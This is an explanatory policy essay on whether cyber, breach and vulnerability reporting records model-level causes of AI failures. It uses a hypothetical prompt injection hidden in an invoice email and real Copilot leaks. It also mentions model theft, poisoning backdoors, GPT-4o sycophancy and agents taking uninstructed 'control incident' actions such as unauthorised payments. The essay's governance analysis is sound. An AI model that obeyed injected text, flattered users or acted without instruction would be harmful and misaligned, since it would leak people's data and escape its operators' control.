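# Whether cyber, breach and outage reporting hides the causes of AI failures

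## What gets reported when an AI system fails, and where the cause can drop out

When a computer system fails badly enough, its owner often has to report it. A hospital that loses patient files notifies a data protection authority, a software company with a security hole in its product publishes a vulnerability record, and a cloud provider explains to customers why its service went down. Governments and industry set up these channels before most organisations used AI, and they now receive reports of AI failures too. It is an open question in AI governance whether the reports record the part played by the AI model, meaning the trained component at the core of the system rather than the ordinary software around it. If they don't, one fault in a widely used model could recur in hundreds of organisations and look like a series of unrelated failures.

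In an invented example, the staff of a travel agency have an AI assistant that can read the shared inbox, search the customer database and send email. A software vendor sells the assistant, and the language model inside it comes from a third company, the developer. An email arrives that looks like a supplier's invoice but also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to collect customer records and email them to an outside address. The assistant follows the instructions and sends out 6,000 records, though nobody at the agency has opened the message. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that a model is given as data but follows as an instruction. The agency learns of the leak six weeks later, when customers complain of fraud. The vendor then switches the assistant off for nine hours while its engineers change it.

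The agency sends a breach notice, which reports a personal data breach to an authority or to the people affected. The notice lists the date, the number of customers, the kinds of data and the route, a malicious email. The vendor publishes a CVE record, a public entry that gives one software vulnerability a unique number and a description. The description needs only one sentence: command injection in the assistant lets an attacker obtain information over a network. The vendor's outage report lists nine hours of downtime, an emergency security change as the reason, and the time of restoration. All three documents are accurate, but someone who read them would not learn which model and version the assistant ran on, why it treated a stranger's email as an order, or whether other products built on the same model do the same.

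The invented CVE sentence is close to a real one. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information without any action by the user. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has a one-sentence description that begins "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot". The entry has a dash in place of the affected version and does not name the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the information that would show how and why the assistant complied.

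Attackers are trying the method too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to extract data from Copilot by email. Microsoft has patched all three, and the finders know of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The EchoLeak entry likewise lists exploitation as "none". So the flaws and the hostile emails are real, and the travel agency's case adds a successful theft.

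### Three kinds of AI involvement

"AI incident" has several competing definitions, and people use it for at least three kinds of event. All of them are AI-involved failures, meaning events in which an AI system took part, whether or not the model caused them.

An attacker may use AI as a tool. For example, a criminal has a chatbot write a convincing email, and an employee falls for it. The victim's own systems need not contain any AI. Writing the email may itself count as a failure of the chatbot, since developers train models to refuse such requests, but the victim never sees the attacker's tool and can hardly report on it.

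Other failures are ordinary ones in the code, access rights or human checks around an AI product. For example, a vendor might leave its assistant's chat logs open to the internet, the kind of mistake companies made long before chatbots. Some cases are harder to classify. In April 2026, the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) called it the country's first reported AI-related data breach. An employee had asked an AI tool for a program to send a mass email in batches, and the code it produced showed each recipient the addresses of everyone else in a batch of 1,000. The employee tested the program by checking activity logs but did not look at the content of the test email. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) attributed the breach to human error and said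 the AI tool had not malfunctioned.

That finding is reasonable, since checking the test email would have prevented the mailing. But a competent programmer would probably have hidden the addresses without being told to. If the same tool writes the same code for other firms, part of the cause lies in the tool, and no one would notice if each case were put down to human error. Chee does not name the tool.

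The cause that could go unreported in the travel agency example is a model-level one, meaning that it lies in the model's training, weights (the numbers that training sets) or learned behaviour, rather than in the code, access rights or people around it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the best argument for classing prompt injection this way. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database engine can keep data and commands strictly separate. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a small chunk of text, from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the stranger's email. Developers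 can train a model to give priority to its user, which makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible.

A model-level cause is seldom the only one. The agency had let its assistant search the whole customer database and write to strangers. David C recommends that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party, a rule that would have prevented the theft. Real attacks also mix causes. *Une vulnérabilité critique de Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that *SearchLeak*, another Copilot flaw, combined prompt injection with a timing fault in how the product displayed web content. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain. System factors, such as training data or the surrounding code, predispose an AI agent to fail, and contextual factors, such as a hostile email, set the failure off. The last link is "cognitive errors", their term for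 observable flaws in how the agent handles its inputs. Their system factors are broader than model-level causes because they include ordinary code.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities of known types, so there is no need for a register of those, and reports should instead show which ones attackers actually exploit. By that standard, if every language model is open to prompt injection, reporting only that one followed instructions in an email adds nothing new. The useful facts would be which model it was, how often it complies, and whether an update made it worse.

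Attackers' use of AI and ordinary software failures matter here mainly because they distort counts of AI failures. Of the nine collections of AI incidents that Bieringer and colleagues compared, seven included general security incidents and six included attackers' use of AI. The total in such a collection can rise because criminals use AI to write more convincing emails, even if models fail no more often.

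### What each kind of report was built to do

A reporting regime is a set of rules for who must report which events, to whom, by when and with what content. Four kinds of regime cover most of the AI failures discussed here, and each was designed for readers with a particular job.

Cyber incident reporting serves the victim's security team, other possible targets, and the national agencies that warn them. Bieringer and colleagues define a security incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, or could jeopardise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. They say the aims of reporting are to understand risks, learn from attacks, restore operations and settle who is accountable. For the travel agency, the most useful details to share quickly are the sender's address and the hidden text, so that others can block them.

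Breach reporting serves the people whose data got out, who may need to change a password or replace a passport, and the authority that judges whether the organisation protected them properly. *Voluntary Undertaking by Cycle & Carriage Industries Pte Ltd*, a record from the same Singapore regulator, PDPC, lists the dates, the number of people affected (147,110) and the types of data. It also describes how an intruder used a compromised service account on the company's Salesforce platform, created a new administrator account and exported customer data. The record traces the cause to the compromised account, which is about as much detail as an authority needs to judge whether a company guarded its accounts.

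Vulnerability reporting began to take its present form in 1999, with the CVE list. It serves people who maintain software, who need to know that they are discussing the same flaw, how severe it is and whether a fix exists. Severity gets close attention. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because they disagreed on whether the damage reached beyond the flawed component. The reporting system is built around software that outsiders can inspect. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had no patch to install, and Bieringer and colleagues point out that companies generally keep their models confidential.

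Infrastructure reporting developed around telephone networks, power grids and, later, cloud services. Regulators and customers want to know how long a service was down, how many people lost it and when it came back. Engineers often add an analysis of the cause to help keep the service running. The travel agency's assistant ran without interruption while it was sending out the records, so an outage report would cover only the nine hours when the vendor was repairing it.

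None of these readers needed to know about the model, so leaving it out of the forms was not an oversight. A customer whose passport number was stolen needs a new passport whichever model leaked it. The model's name matters to people comparing failures across organisations, such as the developer, a regulator of AI models or another company that uses the same model, but the four regimes were not designed for them.

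### Five points at which the cause can drop out

A model-level cause can disappear at five points between a single event and a count of similar events: trigger, form, knowledge, coding and joining. The distinction matters because fixing one does little for the others. For instance, adding a question to a breach form doesn't help if the reporter has no way to find the answer.

A trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable under a regime. Suppose the agency's mail filter had stopped the outgoing message. The model would have behaved the same way, but no data would have left and no service would have stopped, so the agency would probably have had nothing to report. Legal thresholds differ, but many depend on harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reads the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident as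 requiring such harm, and notes that it leaves out near misses. Only a rule change can widen the trigger to fix this, and that means more work for both reporters and authorities.

Even if an event meets a reporting trigger, the form may have no place for the cause. The cause field is the part of a form or record where the reporter states why the event happened. If the only options are "malicious email", "lost device" and "staff error", an agency will correctly choose "malicious email", and the report won't mention the model. A question about the cause is easy to add, but its wording matters. The European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may bring uninformative answers. The agency could answer "a malicious email" to both questions and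 still leave out the model.

Often the reporter does not know the cause. The agency has the email and perhaps a list of sent messages, the vendor has the code that passed the email to the model, and only the developer knows how it trained the model. On EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could say only that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to its defences to tell which happened. But by Ezell and colleagues' account, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and under a rule like that the travel agency's evidence would have been deleted before the first customer complained. A duty to keep logs and open them to investigators would address this.

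After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. Bieringer and colleagues think it may sometimes be impossible to prove exactly what caused a model's behaviour. In those cases, a report would have to give a suspected cause and label it as suspected.

Coding is the step where someone turns a description into a category. For CVE records, the categories come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weakness types. EchoLeak now carries CWE-74, a general label for injection flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has CWE-77, command injection, so the label seems to have changed. Another Copilot leak, CVE-2025-59252, appears in GCVE (2025) under CWE-77 with a description that mentions neither AI nor a model. A search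 of the descriptions for "AI" would find EchoLeak but miss the other leak, and a count by label would mix both with flaws in ordinary software. The person who chose the label may have known the cause. A more exact label, applied consistently, would help.

The last step is joining, the matching of records across organisations and regimes. The travel agency's breach notice is filed under the agency's name, the CVE record under the vendor's product and the outage report under the vendor's service. If ten vendors had built on the same model and ten of their customers had lost data, there would be thirty documents with nothing in common to search for. Copilot's records are easier to match because one company makes it, but each leak still gets its own number. *CoSnitch*, a chain of flaws that Microsoft patched in 2026, is CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft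 Copilot by continually asking it questions*. SearchLeak is CVE-2026-42824. A search for the product name would find both records, but it would not show whether the same model was involved in both leaks.

A shared identifier would let investigators link related incident reports. Ezell and colleagues want every report to state the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents from the same system. Bieringer and colleagues add that the person reporting must be able to see the version number, which travel agency staff usually cannot. Someone would still have to decide how to count the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many.

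## The case for using existing reports

The travel agency already has to send a breach notice, and its vendor has to write a CVE record and an outage report. The case against adding a fourth report just for AI rests on arguments that security specialists, companies and auditors have mostly made about narrower questions, such as which flaws deserve a CVE number.

### AI as ordinary software

The broadest argument comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a CISA blog post of August 2023, Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system". They say established security practice should apply at every stage of an AI system's life, from design and data management to incident management and retirement. They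 also say that AI engineers should use vulnerability identifiers such as CVE numbers, and that software bills of materials, which list a product's components, should include models and the data they depend on.

Two months later CISA and 13 other governments published joint guidance that applied the same principles to makers of AI systems and models, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023). In workshop slides, Spring (2024) proposed adding updates for generative AI to the existing form on which software suppliers attest that they develop securely. Spring also gave a talk titled "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon 2026, a conference on vulnerability records.

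Some evidence supports them. MITRE's *Weaknesses that are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, an entry in the CWE list, cites the talk and observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities describe weaknesses found in most kinds of software. GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, found two critical flaws in its own AI agent platform that could have let attackers run code remotely. Prompt injection caused neither flaw, according to *SEC536*, a course page from the security training company SANS.

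Lai and Spring also argue that AI-specific problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can instead break into the underlying system. That is true of a badly defended server, but the travel agency's attacker only had to send an email and didn't break into anything.

Even an AI agent has a vendor and an owner, who can both file reports. A speaker quoted by SANS therefore goes too far, for the purposes of reporting, in saying that an agent with tools and permission to act "stops being software" and becomes a privileged actor. Lai and Spring make a more telling concession, that some AI-specific problems will remain after engineers have adopted all the standard practices. Their example is an input designed to make a model misclassify it, which could make a car misbehave on the road. They call such inputs "practically different"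 from the ordinary failures to check input that the CWE list covers.

The argument is a good reason to send AI failures to the authorities that already handle software, but it doesn't settle what the reports should contain. The bill of materials would help with that, because if the vendor's list named the model inside its assistant, investigators could look for other products that contain the same model. However, the agency's breach notice would still not name the model.

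### NVIDIA's two tests

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a narrower claim, about CVE records only. It argues that these records should cover the software that loads and runs a model, and almost never the model itself. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA describes a model as a mathematical system stored in a file, and says the weaknesses that people can patch are in the code around it.

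Before giving a model a CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violated a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a number would help users identify and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Given unrestricted access, an attacker can copy any model's behaviour, extract information about its training data or steer it with hostile inputs, so a number for each model would repeat the same fact.

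NVIDIA offers a comparison with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses a badly written web page to send a database yes-or-no questions, such as whether a password begins with A, and extracts the data one bit at a time. The database works as designed. The fault is in the application that let the questions through, and programmers fix it there. By the same reasoning, a model that follows a hostile email is processing text as designed, and the application should have controlled what reached it.

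Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete fix, as David C explains. The travel agency's vendor can and should stop the assistant from emailing strangers, but the model will still follow some hidden instructions.

NVIDIA's first test also depends on how one describes the model's function. NVIDIA describes it as predicting text, which a model can hardly fail to do. A developer that trains its model to prioritize the user would describe it as doing what the user wants. By that description, the model failed when it followed instructions in a stranger's invoice, and that failure breached the confidentiality of 6,000 records.

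The second test is more useful. For prompt injection in general, the answer is indeed no, because every language model is vulnerable to it. Some faults, however, belong to one version of one model, and an identifier could have pointed to the version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. But flattery violates no security property, so the case would have failed the first test and stayed out of the CVE list.

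NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training data an attacker has poisoned with malicious samples. Such a model may contain a backdoor. An image classifier, for example, might mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track, so a CVE number may be worthwhile, although NVIDIA thinks that checks on where data and files come from often deal with such cases better. It is hard to see why the exception should require an attacker, since a model that picked up an equally reproducible fault by accident would also be a specific file, and its users would have the same reason to stop using it.

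NVIDIA's reasoning has a larger gap if someone extends it from CVE records to incident reports. NVIDIA calls the common attacks properties of machine learning systems "as a class", which is a good reason not to give each model its own CVE number, but someone still has to count the attacks. Road authorities count crashes on ice to decide which roads to grit, even though ice isn't a defect in any car. A regulator might likewise want to know how many data thefts involve prompt injection, whether the number is rising, and whether assistants that can send email account for most of them. It could find this out from incident reports, without CVE numbers for models, as long as the reports recorded the prompt injection and what the assistant was allowed to do. To tell whether prompt injection succeeds more often against some models than others, it would also need the model's name.

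### What duplicate reports cost

American companies already must file many cyber incident reports. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 active federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies and expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). The department's report also found that the agencies used 13 forms and 10 websites, and that only three of the 22 accepted another agency's form, as quoted in Healey (2026), *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* State breach laws and foreign rules add more requirements, including an Indian rule with a six-hour deadline.

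The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since counted 48 federal regulations, from 27 agencies, that require private companies to report cyber incidents (*Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026). Fifteen apply to financial services, and a single firm may fall under several. GAO counted regulations while the department counted requirements, so comparing the two totals doesn't show whether the burden has grown.

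Several participants in GAO's industry panels said that reporting to multiple agencies leaves less time to respond to incidents. In June 2026 CISA held a town hall on its draft rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which would require infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Speakers from the health, car and other industries said the rule would create overlapping reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). The government accepts that overlap is a problem. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

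Most of this evidence is testimony from the companies that have to file the reports, and none of it measures how much longer a response takes. GAO calls the overlapping rules only "potentially duplicative". It is still plausible that they slow the response, especially at a small firm like the travel agency, where the same person may have to fill in the forms and contain the leak.

Duplicate reports can also split the facts about one event between authorities. Suppose the travel agency gave the model's name to a new AI authority and the number of stolen records to the data protection authority. Neither would know how much harm that model had been involved in until someone matched the two reports.

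A single form would avoid this, but it could easily leave out the cause. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), the department found that the content agencies require generally falls into five kinds, which do not include the cause: the identity of the reporting organisation, the impact, the attacker, advice on how people can protect themselves, and the response. CISA's draft rule comes closer because it also covers any vulnerabilities the attacker exploited. In 2023 the department recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form, but as of May 2026 it had not reported on its progress. Duplication is a strong argument against a separate AI report, but a much weaker one against adding a question to a form that companies already have to complete.

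### Staff, powers and data

A new AI channel would also start from nothing, while the existing ones have staff, legal powers and long records. CISA, for example, can issue subpoenas to find out who owns a vulnerable device. In 2023 one of its pilot programmes sent 1,754 warnings to 1,248 organisations about weaknesses that ransomware gangs use, and CISA reported that 852 of the weaknesses appeared to be gone. Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE programme's board, values CVE's "quarter century of lessons learned" and does not want to go back to unconnected databases for each region or industry (todb, 2026, *Dispatch from VulnCon*).

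CISA's power to demand incident reports is more limited. It introduced a more detailed incident form in November 2026, but so far only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, while other organisations do so voluntarily (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The CIRCIA rule would require infrastructure companies to report, but it was more than a year past its legal deadline and still under White House review when the form came out.

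CISA hopes the new form will help it connect related activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. Counting AI failures requires such connections too, but the questions Mascellino describes are about the attack. They cover whether it involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and use the terms of ATT&CK, a standard framework for describing attackers' behaviour. The answers could help link the travel agency's theft to others by the same gang, but probably not to a theft by a different gang, using a different trick, that worked because of the same model.

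Staff are in short supply too. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August 2026, a clear increase from a year earlier. Beardsley writes that the US National Vulnerability Database is struggling to annotate every new CVE record, although a CISA programme has taken over much of that work. These teams may have little time to pursue questions about models. But a new AI body would have to recruit many of the same specialists, so the shortage counts against both options.

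The long history of existing reports is their least convincing advantage. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* finds that US cyber policy lacks reliable measures of its results, and that policymakers still cannot tell how much harm incidents cause. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which considers what cybersecurity could borrow from aviation safety, describes a lack of reliable incident data and a culture of secrecy caused by companies' fear of liability. Decades of reporting have not answered basic questions about ordinary attacks, so there is little reason to expect the same reports to explain AI failures unless the questions on them change. Companies would also fear liability if they reported through a new AI channel.

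### Repair and learning

Healey argues that governments will never harmonise their reporting rules until they know what they need the information for, because the purpose should determine the deadline and the fields. The arguments for using existing reports are also stronger for some purposes than for others.

NVIDIA's argument holds almost entirely if the aim is repair. The travel agency's vendor cannot retrain another company's model, but within hours it can change its own code and cut the assistant's access rights. A CVE record for the assistant serves that purpose well, and extra paperwork on the day of the leak would delay these changes. Only the developer could repair the model. It would need to know how the hidden text got past the model's training, but it could learn that from a direct message with the email attached.

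If the aim is learning, NVIDIA's second test no longer helps, because a fact that is useless to the person fixing one product can still matter to someone comparing hundreds of incidents. The argument against scattered records is stronger. To learn from the travel agency's case, an investigator needs the model, the access rights and the harm in one place, and adding the model's name to an existing report would provide that more easily than sending two reports to two authorities. The agency could also send the name and version weeks after the first notice, which would give it time to get them from the vendor.

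## The case for separate AI reports, or for AI questions in existing ones

Bieringer and colleagues write that applying the existing channels to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail", and they want a dedicated system for AI security reports. Several of them work on security at IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Their claim covers only incidents that an attacker causes, so it applies to the travel agency's theft but not to the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

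### Seven differences from ordinary software

The argument rests on seven differences between cybersecurity and AI security, beginning with secrecy. AI companies usually withhold their models and training data as intellectual property, so outsiders have difficulty reproducing a failure. But much ordinary software is closed too, and companies still report flaws in it. Bieringer and colleagues also suggest that if, for example, a certain string makes a private model output sensitive training data, a researcher could demonstrate the same effect on a public model, and other developers could then test their own. This works only if the researcher has correctly identified the mechanism behind the failure.

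Models also share many of their flaws, so Bieringer and colleagues see no need for a register of these flaws. They want reports to focus on the particular model and the system around it.

A software bug stays in the code until a programmer fixes it, whereas an attack on an AI model may work with one wording and fail with another. Researchers know dozens of ways to compute a harmful change to an input, and hundreds for some attacks. Bieringer and colleagues therefore think AI could produce more security incidents than ordinary software does, although they acknowledge that ordinary software incidents are more common at present. Companies typically involve their engineers, security staff, lawyers and press office when they disclose a serious software flaw, but they couldn't do that for every hostile email.

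Fixes for AI flaws are also weaker. Security researchers normally give a software maker an agreed period to repair a flaw before publishing it, but this delay helps less when no complete repair exists. Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect hostile inputs and release them in batches. Developers could use each batch to harden their next models and could restrict access to current models in the meantime.

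AI faults are harder to attribute because they can enter a model through poor training data, weights that someone else trained, or the training code. Developers also reuse one model for very different tasks. A vision model that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car, but at a supermarket checkout it only misidentifies apples. A useful report has to describe the task, explain the harm, and describe the fault separately from the task, so that companies using the model for something else can recognise it.

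The last of the seven differences is that cyber attacks and AI attacks can have the same result.

### A stolen model

Bieringer and colleagues give the example of model theft. Suppose a company sells access to a model that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. An intruder with a stolen password could copy the model's weights. Or a paying customer could submit 200,000 photographs and use the estimates to train a second model that behaves much like the first. Either way, a rival gets a working copy, and the company might lose the same amount of business.

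The remedies have little in common. Better passwords and tighter server control would prevent the first theft but wouldn't stop the customer, who never broke in. To do that, the company would have to limit the number of queries, watch for unusual bulk use or give less detailed answers. Practitioners seem to classify both events as a leaked model, based on the damage. Bieringer and colleagues concede that the distinction may not matter much in practice yet, but warn that ignoring it can hide the cause and the right remedy.

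This is a good argument for better reports but a weak one for a separate system, because a cyber incident form could distinguish the two thefts by adding one question about whether the thief copied the file or collected the model's answers. Bieringer and colleagues count this problem among five "simple" shortcomings, and propose collecting the attacker's steps and, ideally, the root cause. They call three others complex: intellectual property, responsibility for flaws, and the format of the report. On responsibility, they write that it "remains undetermined" whether gradual changes to cybersecurity reporting will be enough, which is a much weaker claim than "doomed to fail" and easier to defend.

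The number of incidents there could be is a better reason for a new system. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body that would receive reports in machine-readable form, with as little human inspection as possible. It would check that a demonstration on a public model faithfully reproduces the original failure, and would publish only totals where the details are sensitive. They are wary of giving the job to a national government because the manager of the CVE database warned in April 2025 that the database's US funding was running out.

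Under their design, reports must be quick to file, because there may be so many, yet contain much more than a CVE record does. Bieringer and colleagues hope to get the extra detail from existing documents, such as model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended use, training data and test results. The assistant's vendor might be able to provide these, but the travel agency has no model card to attach and may not know that model cards exist.

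### Reports about harm

A separate AI report could also leave out important facts. Bieringer and colleagues criticize general AI incident reports as much as cyber ones. Draft standards for such reports build on an OECD list of fields, which covers who suffered harm and what kind, but not the attacker or the weakness exploited. Such a report on the travel agency would include the 6,000 customers and the fraud, but would have no place for the hidden text. It also wouldn't help anyone decide who should learn of the trick. Other vendors need the details to defend themselves, but publishing them would show criminals which assistants to try.

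The most detailed plan for reporting AI incidents in general comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended requiring organisations to report certain incidents, with voluntary reports and reports from the public to fill the gaps. They drew on the experience of other industries. According to CSET, voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, while transport had investigation boards whose findings on root causes led to safety measures.

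In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out what a mandatory report should contain. Besides the harm, its severity, and the people and companies involved, they want one list of contributing technical factors, such as malfunctions, system vulnerabilities and poisoned data, and another of contributing factors such as weak governance or misuse. Reporters would also have to submit model cards, similar documents for the whole system, and datasheets on the training data.

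Near misses would count too, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. Dixon and Frase would leave out hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event, because requiring reports on them could overwhelm the system.

In the travel agency's case, "system vulnerability" would go in the technical list and "lack of safeguards" in the other. These entries would improve on the breach notice, which mentions only a malicious email, and the model card would identify the model. But "system vulnerability" could also describe an ordinary bug, and the card would not explain why the model followed the instructions in this email, because the developer wrote the card before the theft. Dixon and Frase accept that reporters will not know everything, so they also recommend an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation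 Safety Board does for plane crashes in the United States.

Under their "federated" proposal, a central authority would set minimum requirements for other agencies to adapt. A data protection authority could meet those requirements by changing its breach form rather than creating a separate AI report.

Other proposals would create new reporting systems. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier system, notify a government agency of incidents, and involve the agency in changing their safety procedures afterwards. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with a channel for engineers to describe failures anonymously. Turri would also link incident reports to government registers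 of AI systems. If such a register listed the travel agency's assistant and its model, the travel agency would only need to name the product in its report.

### A few questions on existing forms

A compromise is to keep breach notices, CVE records and outage reports but add questions about which AI system was involved, which model and version it ran on, and what it did. Ezell and colleagues support part of this idea, as they want every report to give the exact version, and CSET's minimum requirements could go into existing forms.

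US policy has moved in a similar direction, though it has concentrated on how organisations respond to incidents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for adding AI "into existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan gives much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, where Raunak and Cihon both work. A response guide sets out whom a security team should call and what it should shut down. It can also include saving the model's version number and logs, which would make a later report more informative, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send them to an authority.

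The guides have changed slowly. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which incidents would justify new text in SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to cyber incident response. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), called the guide's stages "proven" but said organisations were adopting AI faster than they were updating their response plans. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the update to SP 800-61 as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in place of "AI".) Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion piece for a privacy association, urges companies to revise their cyber plans for AI and says that not many have.

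Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list two 2024 bills in Congress, one from Senators Warner and Tillis and one from Representative Ross, that would have established or explored voluntary AI reporting at NIST, which also runs the National Vulnerability Database. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, when unpassed bills lapse unless reintroduced.

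The wording of an added question would matter, because a single box for "AI involved" would count attackers' use of chatbots together with failures of the company's own AI. Nelson lists roles that could serve as answers instead: an AI system may be the target of an attack, deceive someone for an attacker or a defender, or multiply the effort of either side. The travel agency would choose "target" and add that the assistant had sent the records itself.

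An advantage of a single form is that the reporter doesn't need to know an incident's cause before deciding where to send the report. Raunak and Cihon separate attacks on AI, which include prompt injection, from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, and NIST plans different guidance for each. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, sharpened the distinction. This voluntary guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that follow from a prompt injection don't qualify, because the guidance counts them as instructed even though the instruction came from an attacker.

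Suppose the travel agency's staff find that the assistant has emailed 6,000 records to a stranger, but overlook the white text in the invoice. This appears to be a control incident. A week later, someone selects the whole email and sees the text, which shows that it was a cyber incident. If each type of incident had its own reporting channel, the agency would have to withdraw its report and start another, but on a single form it would only have to change one answer.

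The same guidance also supports separate AI reports. NIST, NSA and CISA point out that control incidents and cyber incidents only partly overlap, and give the example of an agent that makes unauthorised payments. If that event didn't have to be reported as a breach, an outage or a cyber incident, nobody would fill in an existing form, so adding AI questions to those forms wouldn't capture it.

### Learning and punishment

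Wei and Heim's study of incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, points to a more general problem with using the same form for everything. It found that few systems try both to help people learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them. People tend to say less to a regulator that can fine them. The travel agency's breach notice goes to an authority that may penalise it for giving the assistant too much access, so its lawyer might well advise against describing frankly what the assistant could do. The company might disclose more in a separate, confidential AI report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a related distinction between continuous sharing of safety knowledge, for learning, and formal notices to a government body. The forum is an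 association of AI developers, which have an obvious interest in keeping the two apart.

Data reported through several channels can still be brought together. Wei and Heim cite a study's estimate that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports arrived through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. Two reports of a bird strike are presumably easy to match by flight and date, but reports of the same theft from the vendor and the travel agency would be harder to match. Separate AI channels would therefore need a shared identifier even more than a single form would.

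### Questions that evidence could answer

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured well, and researchers or authorities could test most of them.

- Can the people who fill in the forms find out which model was involved? An authority could add the question for a year and count how many reporters answer it, on the first day and again after a month. If most leave it blank, a duty on vendors and developers to supply the answer would be worth more than the question.
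- Do attacks work across models? Researchers could take hostile inputs from real incidents and try them on other products. Bieringer and colleagues call this an open question even for known attacks. If the invoice that fooled the travel agency's assistant fools nearly every other assistant, then circulating the email through the cyber channels is more urgent than recording the model. If it fools only one model, the model's name is the most useful fact in the report.
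- How many attacks on AI succeed? Vendors' logs could give a rough figure. An existing office could probably cope with a few hundred serious cases a year, but thousands a day would require the automated system that Bieringer and colleagues describe.
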